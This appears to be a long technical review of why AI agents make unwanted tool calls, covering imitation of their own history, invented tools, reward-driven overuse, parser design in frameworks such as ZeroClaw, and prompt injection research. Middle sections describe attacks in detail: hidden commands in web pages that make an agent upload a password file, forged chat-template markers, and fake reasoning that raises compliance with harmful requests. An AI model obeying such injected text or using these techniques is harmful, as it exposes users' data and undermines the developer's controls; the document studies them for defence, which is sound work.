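Several groups have found that agents imitate their own history. Ji reports that a typical Manus task takes about 50 tool calls, and that an agent reviewing a batch of 20 résumés often repeats similar actions because the context is full of them. The Manus team responds by slightly varying the wording and layout of past actions. Ji's account is based on practical experience, without figures, but it agrees with Domanskii's.

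*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) provides more systematic evidence. It analyzed attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and found strong links from each new reply to the corresponding positions in previous replies. In identical situations, agents with longer contexts imitated their own earlier replies more than agents with shorter contexts did. This comparison holds the situation constant, so it comes closer to isolating the effect of history than the Koog trials do. The researchers then trained models to prefer the less imitative replies, and performance improved across eight environments and one research task.

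*From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) describes a related bias in agents that search the web, which tend to reinforce their earlier choices, right or wrong. Keeping the judgements most vulnerable to this bias separate from the action history reduced it. The paper leaves coding agents to future work.

A model may even imitate a call that has just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that repeat such calls, and examines the effect of the failed call's text separately from that of the error message. It cites a 2022 finding by Xu and colleagues that a sentence becomes more likely each time it appears in the context. Ji, by contrast, recommends leaving failures in the context, because a model that sees the error becomes less likely to try the same thing again. Both could be right, since Manus runs on frontier models and the other work concerns small ones.

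This research concerns which action an agent takes next, or whether it sticks to a choice, and none of the experiments asked an agent to stop acting and write prose. They make Domanskii's explanation credible, but it is still an inference that the tendency to repeat an action also leads an agent to call a tool when asked for a summary.

### Calls to tools that are not there

The `read_dir` call is an example of a known problem. Ji advises against removing tools in the middle of a session because the model may break the schema or invent actions when the history refers to tools that the prompt no longer defines. Manus instead leaves the definitions in place and blocks the tokens that would begin an unwanted call.

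Models also call absent tools when there is no history to imitate. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 296 tools, with two requests for each. In one version, the prompt includes no tools and the user asks for one by name. In the other, the prompt includes one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right answer in both is to say the task is impossible. Another model judged whether the reply made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

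The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool tasks in two ways that differed only in whether the model had to reason before each call.

| Model | No tool offered | Irrelevant tool offered | Score on the tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

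Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, without tools, also raised the rates. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is tied more closely to reasoning than to reinforcement learning in general. The table supports this, but the model that reasoned first also learned far more about using tools, as its score shows, so some of the difference may reflect how much each model learned. The effect was smaller in models whose reasoning users can switch on and off. When no tool was available, switching reasoning on raised the rate from 4.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 5.1% to 8.8% for Qwen3-32B.

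When the researchers told the trained model, "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you," it still called tools in 87.5% of cases where none were available, down from 90.2%. Further training on pairs of good and bad replies lowered that rate to 55.8%, but it also lowered the model's score on real tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34.

In the test with no tools, the user explicitly asks for the missing tool, so the model has to contradict the user to answer correctly. In the Koog case, Domanskii's model could have met the request with ordinary prose. The experiment shows that training can make calls to absent tools much more common, but it doesn't show that a request for a summary would trigger them.

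### Needless calls and the rewards behind them

In a milder failure, the model calls a tool for something it could do unaided. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) measured this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model first tried every problem eight times without tools, and the problems it solved at least half the time counted as simple. The researchers then made tools available and let the model decide whether to use them.

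On the simple problems, six models reached through company interfaces, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, averaged 0.53 calls per problem. Open general-purpose models averaged 0.86, and open models trained for tool use with reinforcement learning averaged 1.42. With tools, average accuracy on these problems fell by 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the group. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because the researchers selected the simple problems using the same kind of tool-free score that they used as the baseline. Tools greatly improved accuracy on the harder problems, from 16% to 46% in the first group.

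Models vary widely around these averages. GPT-5.2 made 0.10 calls per simple problem and DeepSeek-V3.2 made 0.98. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), Harsh Soni tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks, of which 250 needed no tool. Most of the models made needless calls on at most 1.61% of those 250 tasks, but Llama-3.1-70B did so on 77.73%. Qwen2.5-72B, about the same size, handled 98% of them correctly. These are single-turn tasks with no history, so a low rate here does not predict what a model will do after a hundred calls.

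Models also leave out calls that would have helped. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a web search tool and 500 questions about people, places and other entities, then worked out in hindsight when a search improved the answer. GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of the questions, when the best rate would have been 39%. Llama3.2-3B searched every time, though its best rate was 57%, and Mistral 3.1 never searched, though its best rate was 51%. The models are bad at telling which calls are worth making, so they skip some useful calls as well as making unnecessary ones.

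Training can raise or lower the rate. The usual reward in reinforcement learning depends only on whether the final answer is right, so a needless call doesn't reduce it. Zeng and colleagues found that calls increased during such training. When they changed the reward to count efficiency as well, tool use fell by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. Because they changed the reward directly, this is better evidence of causation than the comparison between groups of models.

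*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) notes that many training methods control excess calls with a fixed limit per attempt, and warns that strong penalties early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether. Reinforcement learning does not have to make a model dependent on tools. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes a method that assigns credit to separate segments of an attempt. Two models trained this way scored about the same on GSM8K without tools as they had before training, with one going from 91.6% to 91.4% and the other from 85.3% to 85.6%. These scores show that the models can still work without tools, but not whether they refrain from calling tools that are available.

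*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that models made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls by default on 2,250 tasks. Instructions that discouraged calls also suppressed them on hard tasks, where the models needed them. This hardly matters for compaction, where no call is useful, and may be why a ban on tool calls suits a request for a summary even though it would hurt an agent's ordinary work.

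In the same experiments, asking Llama-3.3-70B to reason first lowered its accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%, because the model described its intention to call a tool but never wrote a valid call. In *The Reasoning Trap*, reasoning instead made the Qwen models more likely to call tools they didn't have. The effect of reasoning on tool calling therefore varies with the model and setting.

### Habits from a particular framework

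Training on agent sessions could teach a model to keep calling tools even if no reward favoured it, because the assistant in those sessions usually follows one tool result with another call. Developers already worry about models learning the wrong conventions this way. *FinTrace* (2026), which trained models on financial tasks, removed "ghost" calls from its data, which the original model had written as plain text and which were never run. It also removed instructions for a calling protocol that would not exist when the trained model was in use.

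Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, describes what looks like a learned habit. He works with Pi, an agent framework whose editing tool takes a list of changes, each with an old text and a new text. In July 2026 he found that two of Anthropic's newer models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added fields that are not in the tool's schema, such as `requireUnique` or `matchCase`. The old and new texts were correct in the calls he inspected, but Pi rejected the calls because of the extra fields. Neither older Claude models nor the OpenAI Codex models he tested did this.

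Fresh prompts never produced the error, but when Ronacher continued another user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved that rate, and strict decoding eliminated the errors in his runs.

Ronacher's main hypothesis is that Anthropic trains its newer models in Claude Code or something similar. Claude Code's own editing tool has a flat list of fields, including an optional one called `replace_all`, and the program silently drops fields it doesn't recognise. A call with an invented field would therefore succeed and earn its reward, so training would not discourage it. He studied Claude Code's compressed program files but has no access to Anthropic's training, and he presents this as a guess. It fits the facts well, though it doesn't explain why only some long sessions trigger the error.

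The finding concerns how a model fills in a call, not whether it makes one. It is relevant to summaries because history and training seem to act together. In Ronacher's tests, the problem occurred only after a long session, yet the same kind of session had not caused trouble with older models. The Claude Code figures show a similar pattern, with a problem that appears in long sessions and is far more common in the newer model.

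### Telling the causes apart

Repetition, agent training, declared tools and rewards for calling tools usually occur together in a working agent, so we cannot tell from its failures how much each contributes. Experiments could measure each factor's effect by changing one at a time and keeping the final request for a summary the same.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
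|---|---|---|
| Repetition in the context | The number of earlier calls, with the length of the transcript held constant | More calls in the history lead to more calls in place of summaries |
| Training on agent sessions | The model: versions saved before and after that training | The later version calls more often, even after a short history |
| Tools still declared | The tool list: full or empty | The rate falls when the list is empty |
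| Rewards for calling | The reward, in two otherwise identical training runs | The model that pays for needless calls makes fewer of them |

Each test needs many replies per condition, because a handful of trials will usually show no failures when the failure rate is near 3%. Even with 36 requests, a model that fails 2.79% of the time would produce no failures in more than a third of experiments.

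Domanskii tried the empty tool list once. Zeng and colleagues changed the reward, but measured the result on mathematics problems. Tests would also have to vary repetition and training together, because a model without agent training might ignore a hundred calls that a trained one would imitate, in which case neither factor would be the cause by itself. The transcripts would have to be free of hidden instructions, which can prompt calls for a different reason. Anthropic could start testing the first row by comparing the fallback rate in sessions with few calls and sessions with many, using records it probably already has.

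## How the text a model reads can change what it calls

A model may call a tool because something it has just read asked for the call, as well as because of a long run of earlier calls or habits it learned in training. Suppose an office assistant opens an email to summarise it, and one sentence asks the reader to forward last month's internal messages to an outside address. If the assistant then calls `send_email`, the request in the email is the likely cause. Nothing in Domanskii's account suggests that the Koog agent, which answered a request for a summary with another call, had read any text asking for that call.

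### Continuing, copying and obeying

Text can lead to a call in at least three ways. The model may continue a pattern, writing another call because the context already contains many. It may copy a call that appears in the text, such as a line in a log. Or it may obey an instruction, turning a request in ordinary words into a call. "Obey" here means only that the request determines what the model calls, and implies nothing about intention.

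| Route | Observations that point to it |
|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern | The call fits the task in progress and matches no call or request in the text. Calls become rarer when earlier calls are taken out of the context. |
| Copying a call | The call reproduces accidental details, such as an old date or a misspelt name. It still appears when any request to run it is deleted. |
| Obeying an instruction | The text contains a request but no ready-made call. When the request changes, the call changes with it. |

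A single transcript seldom shows whether the model copied a call or obeyed an instruction. If an email contains both a finished call and a sentence asking the reader to run it, either could have led to the model's call, and an investigator would have to delete each in turn and run the model again to find out. The clearest case of obeying is an instruction in, say, French that contains no tool name or call format, so the model has to supply both.

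These influences can also combine. A hundred earlier calls might narrow the gap between the model's scores for writing prose and for starting a call, and a hidden instruction might then close it.

Users often want an agent to follow the instructions in a document. Someone who asks a coding agent to follow the installation steps in a manual gives the manual some authority, but nobody has authorised the instruction in a prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, describes the attack as hiding an instruction in content that an agent will process during a task. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises it. Security researchers call this attack "indirect" injection, to distinguish it from a user's own attempt to override the developer's instructions.

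The resulting call is correctly formed, appears in the right place and comes from the model. It lacks only permission, and the parser and dispatcher usually have no record of whether permission was given.

### Recognising the source or recognising the attack

An agent could resist the email in two ways. It could recognise that the sentence came from a tool result, which has no authority to give orders, and ignore the request however the attacker words it. Or it could recognise a request to send internal messages to a stranger as a familiar kind of attack. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, ICML 2026) calls the first role perception and the second attack memorisation, a distinction taken from earlier work by Wang and colleagues. The paper argues that current models rely mostly on memorisation, because they infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than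 from its role label. It calls this role confusion.

When a model follows a command in a web page, its behaviour alone can't show whether it mistook the command for the user's or recognised the source and complied anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore looked inside the network for the role the model had assigned to the text.

### How the role probes work

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers called its hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from those numbers. In ordinary conversations, the role label always matches the style of the text. For example, user turns contain questions, and reasoning turns sound like reasoning. A probe trained to identify roles from these conversations could therefore learn the style and miss the effect of the label.

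Ye and colleagues avoided this by keeping the text the same. They took 250 passages of non-conversational web text and wrapped each one in the markers of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. That gave about 1,250 sequences, or 1.28 million tokens, for each model. They discarded the markers' own hidden states and trained the probe to tell from those of the remaining tokens which markers surrounded the passage. Because the five versions had identical wording, the probe could only use the markers' effect on those tokens.

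The probe gives each role $r$ a probability, using the same kind of formula that turns scores into next-token probabilities:

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{s} e^{w_s \cdot h_t + b_s}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, and training sets the weights $w_r$ and the offset $b_r$ for each role. A token's "CoTness" is its probability for reasoning. "CoT" is short for "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's written reasoning. "Userness" and "Toolness" are the corresponding probabilities for the user and tool roles. The scores below are averages over many tokens, mostly from a middle layer.

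Many models put their reasoning before the final answer in the same assistant turn, so a probe might learn to recognise the answer by its distance from the start. As a further control, the researchers put random filler in the reasoning block before the answer, and matching filler at the start of the sequences for the other roles.

### One conversation under three sets of labels

The main demonstration uses a short conversation about growing tomatoes, with two questions from a user and the reasoning and answers of gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's downloadable models. The probe's training data contained no conversations. With the correct labels, the reasoning scored 85% on CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the answers.

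Then the researchers removed every role label without changing the words. The reasoning still scored 83%. Finally, they wrapped the whole conversation, including the reasoning, in the markers of a single user turn. The reasoning scored 85% on CoTness and only 2% on Userness, even though it was now labeled as the user's text.

A probe that had only labels to learn from was therefore responding to style. Ye and colleagues infer that the network encodes "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" along the same internal direction, and that style has a stronger effect than the label when they conflict.

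For an agent that uses tools, the more important conflict occurs when text in a tool result sounds like a user. The researchers tested this on four models, with 200 conversations from two public collections. They scored the user's messages once with the correct label and once with the whole conversation inside tool markers.

| Model | Userness under the user label | Userness under the tool label | Toolness under the tool label |
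|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The label has some effect, but a small one compared with style. If the label determined the scores, the middle column would be near zero and the last near 100%. Userness does fall by 3 to 12 points, so the paper's claim that the tag "is ignored" in the reasoning example is slightly too strong. Text in the assistant's style moved even less, keeping an Assistantness of 85% to 98% inside tool markers.

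Position is a cue as well as style. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text near the start of a sequence scored close to 100% on "Systemness", while a correctly labelled system prompt placed 100 tokens into the sequence scored about 5%. System prompts normally come first, and the model seems to have learned to recognise them by position, either as well as by label or instead of it.

### A thousand attempts on one agent

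Internal scores matter here only if they are connected to what an agent does. Ye and colleagues gave an agent running gpt-oss-20b access to a command line and asked it to summarise a web page. Its workspace contained a hidden file of simulated passwords. The page, one of ten Wikipedia articles, contained a command to send that file to an outside server. The command's wording stayed the same, but the text around it had 212 versions. Some labelled the command as coming from a user, a tool or some other source, and others gave no indication of its source. An attempt counted as a success if the agent sent the file.

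The researchers sampled 1,000 combinations of version and page and measured the Userness of the command's tokens alone. In the group of attempts with the lowest Userness, 2% succeeded. The success rate rose almost steadily with Userness, to 70% in the highest group.

Userness was still strongly related to success in a regression that controlled for whether the page claimed to be quoting a user, with a coefficient of 6.01 and a standard error of 1.30. This suggests that Userness wasn't only a stand-in for that claim. Ten more points of Userness went with about 1.8 times the odds of success ($e^{0.601} \approx 1.8$). The probe's score was available before the model began its reply, so it isn't a by-product of a decision to comply.

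In another experiment, the researchers changed the style directly. They had a second model write fake reasoning in the target model's style, and put it in the user's message next to a harmful request. Six OpenAI models that had complied with 0–4% of requests under standard attacks now complied with between 17% and more than 80%. Absurd justifications in the fake reasoning, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

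Rewording the fake reasoning in plainer prose, while keeping its argument, cut its average success rate from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, it also cut the text's average CoTness, the probe's measure of how much text resembles reasoning, from 79% to 29%. The model's genuine reasoning scored 68%, lower than the original forgery. The rewording test is the paper's best evidence that style changes behaviour, because the researchers altered the style themselves. Rewording can also change other things, such as emphasis, but the plainer versions are unlikely to have failed for being less convincing, since even silly justifications succeeded.

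The same trick worked through tool results. In 100 attempts per model to make an agent upload a secret file, an ordinary injected command succeeded at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding fake reasoning raised the success rates to between 56% and 70%.

### What a linear probe cannot prove

A probe shows that a simple formula can extract something from a hidden state, but not that the rest of the network uses it. The agent trials make it more likely that the network does, but they varied the text around the command, which could have affected Userness and compliance separately. A more direct test would keep the text fixed, shift the hidden states along the probe's direction and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

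High Userness might mean "this is how a user talks" rather than "my user is telling me this". In the tool-label test, a tool result contained an entire conversation, and tracking which lines a user spoke would be useful to a model reading such a transcript. On neutral web text, the markers could be enough to slightly raise a feature for how users talk, and a probe trained on that text would learn it. The network might hold the true label somewhere else, where the probe gives it little weight. Ye and colleagues qualify the claim of a single shared feature in a footnote, saying that it holds "up to overlapping linear projections".

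Some agents resisted ordinary injections almost every time. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance to memorised attacks, but a label signal that the probe misses would produce the same result.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. The probes covered four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and all 1,000 agent trials used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two from OpenAI. In *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), a plainer account of the work, Ye and colleagues add that gpt-oss-20b separates all the roles unusually well, while in many other models reasoning is harder to distinguish from the other roles. The tomato conversation is therefore a favourable example. The broader result, that user-style text keeps most of its Userness under a tool label, held in all four models.

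A model can confuse roles even without an attacker. The same account describes a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and in a later turn treats it as one. An agent that does this could mistake its own text for the user's approval of an action.

### Forged structure in tool results

Besides using misleading wording, an attacker can imitate the markers that separate turns, so that part of a tool result looks like the end of that result and the start of a message from a sender with more authority. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) compared ordinary injected instructions with ones written in the target model's own chat format, using six models with public chat templates and two standard sets of agent tasks. On AgentDojo, ordinary injections succeeded 5.18% of the time on average and the imitations 32.05%. On InjecAgent, the imitations raised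 the average from 15.13% to 45.90%.

On InjecAgent, the gain was from 0% to 57.3% for GLM-4.5 but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2, whose template has weak boundaries between roles. Chang and colleagues suggest that models give an imitation more authority when the markers it copies are clearer. The comparison is weak evidence for this, since the models differ in many other ways.

They also added an imitation of the model's tool-call markers, which raised success further in nine of the ten comparisons. The addition also repeated the attacker's request, so the markers may not account for the whole increase. Still, two effects seem to work together, with the instruction specifying the action and the call-shaped text making a call the likely continuation.

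Two different failures can produce results like these. The first occurs when the software that builds the prompt converts imitation markers into the real special tokens. The model then receives the same input as if a new turn had begun, so even a model that is good at tracking sources could not tell the difference. Many providers prevent this by splitting such strings into ordinary text tokens. If the model still complies with the imitation, the failure is in how the model processes the cues. Chang and colleagues found that altered markers could still work, and that markers from one model's format could work on another, including closed models whose templates are not public. Filtering out exact matches would therefore solve only part of the problem.

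In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such forgeries. Their attacks succeeded 79.76% of the time on average across seven closed-source agents in AgentDojo, including ones built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3. They also examined 942 commercial agents and found more than 70 vulnerabilities, which the vendors confirmed. Most of the models in both papers are now several generations old, so the success rates are weak evidence about the newest ones. The vulnerabilities in commercial agents are harder to dismiss as outdated, because an agent's safety depends partly on software that a better model doesn't replace.

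### Training models to rank their sources

Developers have been training models to resist injection for some time. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of roles like the one in the harmony format. Ye and colleagues review later studies, which found that moving an instruction to a different role often left the output unchanged, and that fine-tuning could teach a model to rely on position instead of role.

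Scores have since improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the share of indirect injections its models withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra scored 99.99% on tests of the instruction hierarchy, and OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. The company trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses GPT-Red evaluations for these scores, so they may overstate how well the model resists other kinds of attacker.

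Claude Fable 5.1 did well on a test by Gray Swan, an outside firm that collected 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one try, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. Within fifteen tries, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks against that model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The two tests used different attacks, so these figures give only a rough idea of the improvement.

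### Why fixed tests and persistent attackers disagree

The same Anthropic card contains much higher numbers. Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios and gives it 200 attempts at each. In 2026 the firm built a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning.

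| Model | Fixed benchmark, one try | Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with injection filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |

Opus 5 is the most striking case. According to Anthropic, the model's system card reported that its largest gains in agentic safety were in resisting prompt injection, and it looks strong on the fixed benchmark. It resisted the first version of Shade better than either Fable model did, but the second version succeeded against it nine times out of ten.

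These numbers answer different questions. Let $p_a$ be the chance that attack $a$ succeeds. A fixed benchmark with $m$ attacks reports roughly the average, while someone who can keep trying is looking for the maximum:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a=1}^{m} p_a \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \max_a\, p_a$$

An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that 99 attacks never work and one always does, and anyone who finds that one can reuse it. The maximum success rate also covers attacks nobody has listed yet, including variations on ones that models have learned to refuse.

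An attack is also more likely to succeed if the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent chance $q$ of success, at least one of $k$ attempts would succeed with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. At Astra's failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance. Real attempts aren't independent, though. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, from which the formula predicts 99% with a hundred, but the benchmark measured 63%. Attacks probably almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others, so a single average is a poor guide to how vulnerable a particular agent is.

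Human testers have the same advantages as Shade and can also think of new approaches. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that human attackers could routinely break models that scored almost perfectly on fixed tests. Both Anthropic and Ye and colleagues cite this result.

The high rates probably overstate how often real attacks would succeed. Shade practises on the test scenarios and gets hundreds of tries, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with each attempt. Anthropic calls the conditions "deliberately permissive". Fable 5.1's results also largely reflect a different model. When a request triggers a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests, the system passes it to the older Opus 4.8, and every successful attack by the stronger Shade came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful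 attack. That is encouraging, but those requests hadn't triggered a filter, so they may have been easier. Gray Swan had also trained the first Shade on earlier Claude models, which may have suited its attacks to the older model.

The fixed score is a fair guide to how an agent will fare against recycled injections it happens to encounter on the web, while the adaptive score is closer to what a determined attacker with time to practise might achieve. The filters in the last column check tool results before the model acts on them. Other designs go further and separate the part of the system that reads untrusted text from the part that can act.

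Neither kind of score shows whether newer models have become better at recognising sources or have learned more attacks. Ye and colleagues report that leading closed models now mostly resist fake reasoning, apparently because they have learned to disregard reasoning that doesn't match their own style. This explanation is inferred from the models' behaviour, since Ye and colleagues have not probed them. They also see drawbacks: a model that discounts its own reasoning may act on it less reliably, and people who read the reasoning to understand the model would learn less from it. One test of whether a model recognises sources would put the same harmless but unusual instruction in a user turn and in a tool result, in many wordings that resemble no known attack. A model that recognises sources should always follow the instruction in the user turn and ignore the one in the tool result, even when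 the tool result is written exactly as the user writes.

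## How software decides which text is a call, and the two ways it goes wrong

A hidden instruction can change what a model writes, but it can't change a file or inbox unless a parser finds a call in the reply. The parser can make two kinds of error. It may extract a call from text that nobody meant as a request, such as a quoted example, or it may miss a real request, which then never runs. Fixing one error often makes the other more common.

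### Four ways to find a call

Parsers find calls in four main ways, and many parsers combine several of them.

```
TOKEN MATCHING
  for each token the model generates:
    if its number is the reserved number for "call opens":
      collect tokens up to "call closes" and read them as a call

TAG MATCHING
  turn all the tokens into characters
  for each stretch between an opening tag and a closing tag:
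    read the stretch as a call

WHOLE-REPLY MATCHING
  trim blank space from both ends of the reply
  if the rest is a single piece of valid JSON that names a tool:
    read it as a call

PROSE SEARCH
  go to the next { or [ in the reply
  if valid JSON starts there and names a tool:
    read it as a call and continue after it
  otherwise move on by one character
```

A model can write a marker as one reserved token or spell out the same characters with several ordinary tokens. The two look the same to a reader, but their token numbers differ, and token matching depends on that difference. Tag matching runs after software has turned the tokens into characters, so it treats both spellings alike.

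A parser may have a marker's number without matching on it. EasyDeL, an open-source library for running models, looks up the number of the marker that opens a Llama model's calls. Its method for complete replies nevertheless uses prose search, extracting JSON and ignoring the text around it. vLLM's *llama tool parser* works similarly, and starts searching if the reply contains either the marker or an opening brace.

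Suppose a user asks the office assistant what a deletion request looks like, and the model replies:

```
A request to delete a file looks like this:
CALL-OPENS {"name": "delete_file", "arguments": {"path": "notes.txt"}} CALL-CLOSES
The file stays where it is until a program runs the request.
```

| Method | Does the sample run? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Token matching | Only if the model wrote the markers as reserved tokens | Ordinary tokens that spell the same characters have other numbers |
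| Tag matching | Yes | The characters match |
| Whole-reply matching | No | The sentences around the call make the reply invalid as JSON |
| Prose search | Yes | The JSON is enough, with or without tags |

Whole-reply matching leaves the file intact only because the model's reply also included an explanation. If the user had asked for only the JSON, the reply would have contained just the sample, and the parser would have extracted it. The method also misses real requests that follow a phrase like "Let me check that for you."

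Token matching could be better at telling real calls from quoted ones, because a model could use the reserved tokens only for real calls and spell out the markers in ordinary tokens when it gives an example. But a model trained only on text where the marker is a reserved token may well use that token when it quotes a call too.

An answer that quotes a call marker can lose text even when no tool runs. NVIDIA lists a known fault in the newer of Dynamo's two generations of parser that, in one case, removes everything after a quoted opening marker. Even when a developer forbids tool calls for a request, Dynamo deletes the call markup it recognises from the visible text, so a tutorial on tool calls could lose its examples.

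### Fifteen hours of prose search

ZeroClaw is an open-source agent framework that connects models to services such as Telegram and Discord. Its tools include a shell, which runs commands on the computer. ZeroClaw's *Commit graph* (2026), the project's log of changes, shows how its parser grew over nine days in February 2026. (The times below are five hours behind UTC.)

| Date | What ZeroClaw's parser began to do |
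|---|---|
| 15 February, 14:43 | Run calls that a model writes between tags |
| 15 February, 20:21 | Accept the JSON layout of OpenAI's interface, which MiniMax and some other providers return |
| 15 February, 23:21 | Search the whole reply for JSON if it finds no other call |
| 16 February, 14:17 | Leave JSON in prose alone |
| 18 February | Accept code blocks labelled `tool_call`, and then several one-line formats |
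| 21 February | Accept mismatched closing tags and abbreviated calls |
| 24 February | Accept code blocks labelled `tool` with a tool's name |

A commit titled *fix(agent): robust tool-call parsing for noisy model outputs* added the prose search. The noisy outputs came mostly from models that people ran on their own machines. These models surrounded their calls with chat or put them in code blocks. The commit included a test with a typical reply, in which the model says it is creating the file and then gives untagged JSON for writing `hello.py`. To pass the test, the parser had to extract one call.

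About fifteen hours later, another developer changed the test to require that the parser extract no calls from the same reply. The reason, according to a comment in ZeroClaw's code, is that an email, file or web page could contain JSON that imitates a call, and the software would run it if the model repeated it. Calls must therefore use either OpenAI's layout or ZeroClaw's own tags, which the comment says "ensures only the LLM's intentional tool calls are executed."

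The change did close the easiest route, because a model that copies a stranger's bare JSON into a summary no longer triggers the call. But the conclusion is wrong. A model can copy tags as easily as JSON, as in the earlier example of the repeated log line, so the presence of a tag doesn't show why the model wrote it. ZeroClaw's code is public, so an attacker can look up which tags to use. Chang and colleagues found that imitating a model's own call markers usually made injected instructions more effective.

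The developers also kept a step that they had changed the night before to accept more formats. ZeroClaw first tries to read the whole reply as JSON, and in that version the step accepts either OpenAI's layout or a bare object with a name and arguments. A reply consisting of one untagged call would therefore still run, contrary to the comment.

Two days later, *feat(agent): add GLM-style tool call parsing* (adisusilayasa, 2026) moved the parser further from the rule. It added support in ZeroClaw for the call formats used by GLM models, which come from the Chinese developer Zhipu. When the parser finds no call in tags or code blocks, it now examines the reply line by line.

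| Line in the reply | What the parser extracts |
|---|---|
| `shell/command>ls -la` | The shell command `ls -la` |
| `https://example.com/api` | A shell command that downloads the address |
| `web_search/query>cheap flights` | The shell command `cheap flights` |
| `input/output > see below` | A call to a tool named `input` |

The first two lines come from the patch's own tests, and the results for the other two follow from its code. ZeroClaw's dispatcher would find no tool named `input`, and `cheap flights` is not a command on most computers, so those mistakes would usually be harmless. The web address is more worrying because an assistant that ends its answer with a source on a separate line would download that source without anyone asking. If an attacker persuaded a model to print a link with a password in it, downloading the link would also send the password to the attacker's server.

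adisusilayasa inserted this code directly above the security comment and left the comment unchanged. Less than an hour and a half later came ZeroClaw's *fix(agent): harden glm tool-call parsing and scope PR*, which rejects addresses containing spaces and adds escaping for quotation marks. It also adds "explicit" GLM formats to the comment's list of accepted wrappers, but bare web addresses, which have no wrapper at all, still become commands. In the same commit, the parser starts accepting an opening tag with no closing tag. The sentence about intentional calls stayed.

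Accepting labelled code blocks as tool calls causes a different problem. Writers also use code blocks to mark text as an example, so ZeroClaw now runs some examples as calls.

Each format came from a model whose real requests were failing, so the additions don't look careless. But each one also widened the range of ordinary text that could be executed as a call. The effects can also reach other software. *Module parser* documents another parser that ports ZeroClaw's code "for maximum resilience".

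### Requests that stay in the prose

In April 2025, a developer on the support forum of Vapi, a platform for voice agents, described an assistant that was supposed to transfer callers to one of two numbers. The thread, *Model speaks the transfer tool call instead of tra...*, quotes one call. The assistant found the right company in its client list and promised to connect the caller in a moment. It then read out "Tool code, transfer call tool" and a detail that the developer removed from the post, but it didn't transfer the call. This happened every time, with both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

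The fault was probably in the setup, because the developer later fixed it by following Vapi's documentation more closely, though without saying what had been wrong. Wilson, who writes for LiveKit, which makes its own voice agent framework, describes a similar agent that recited "call colon finish underscore conversation" to a customer. He argues that this is mainly a problem with open models and that OpenAI's models work everywhere. But the Vapi case shows that a GPT model can fail the same way when something else in the system is wrong.

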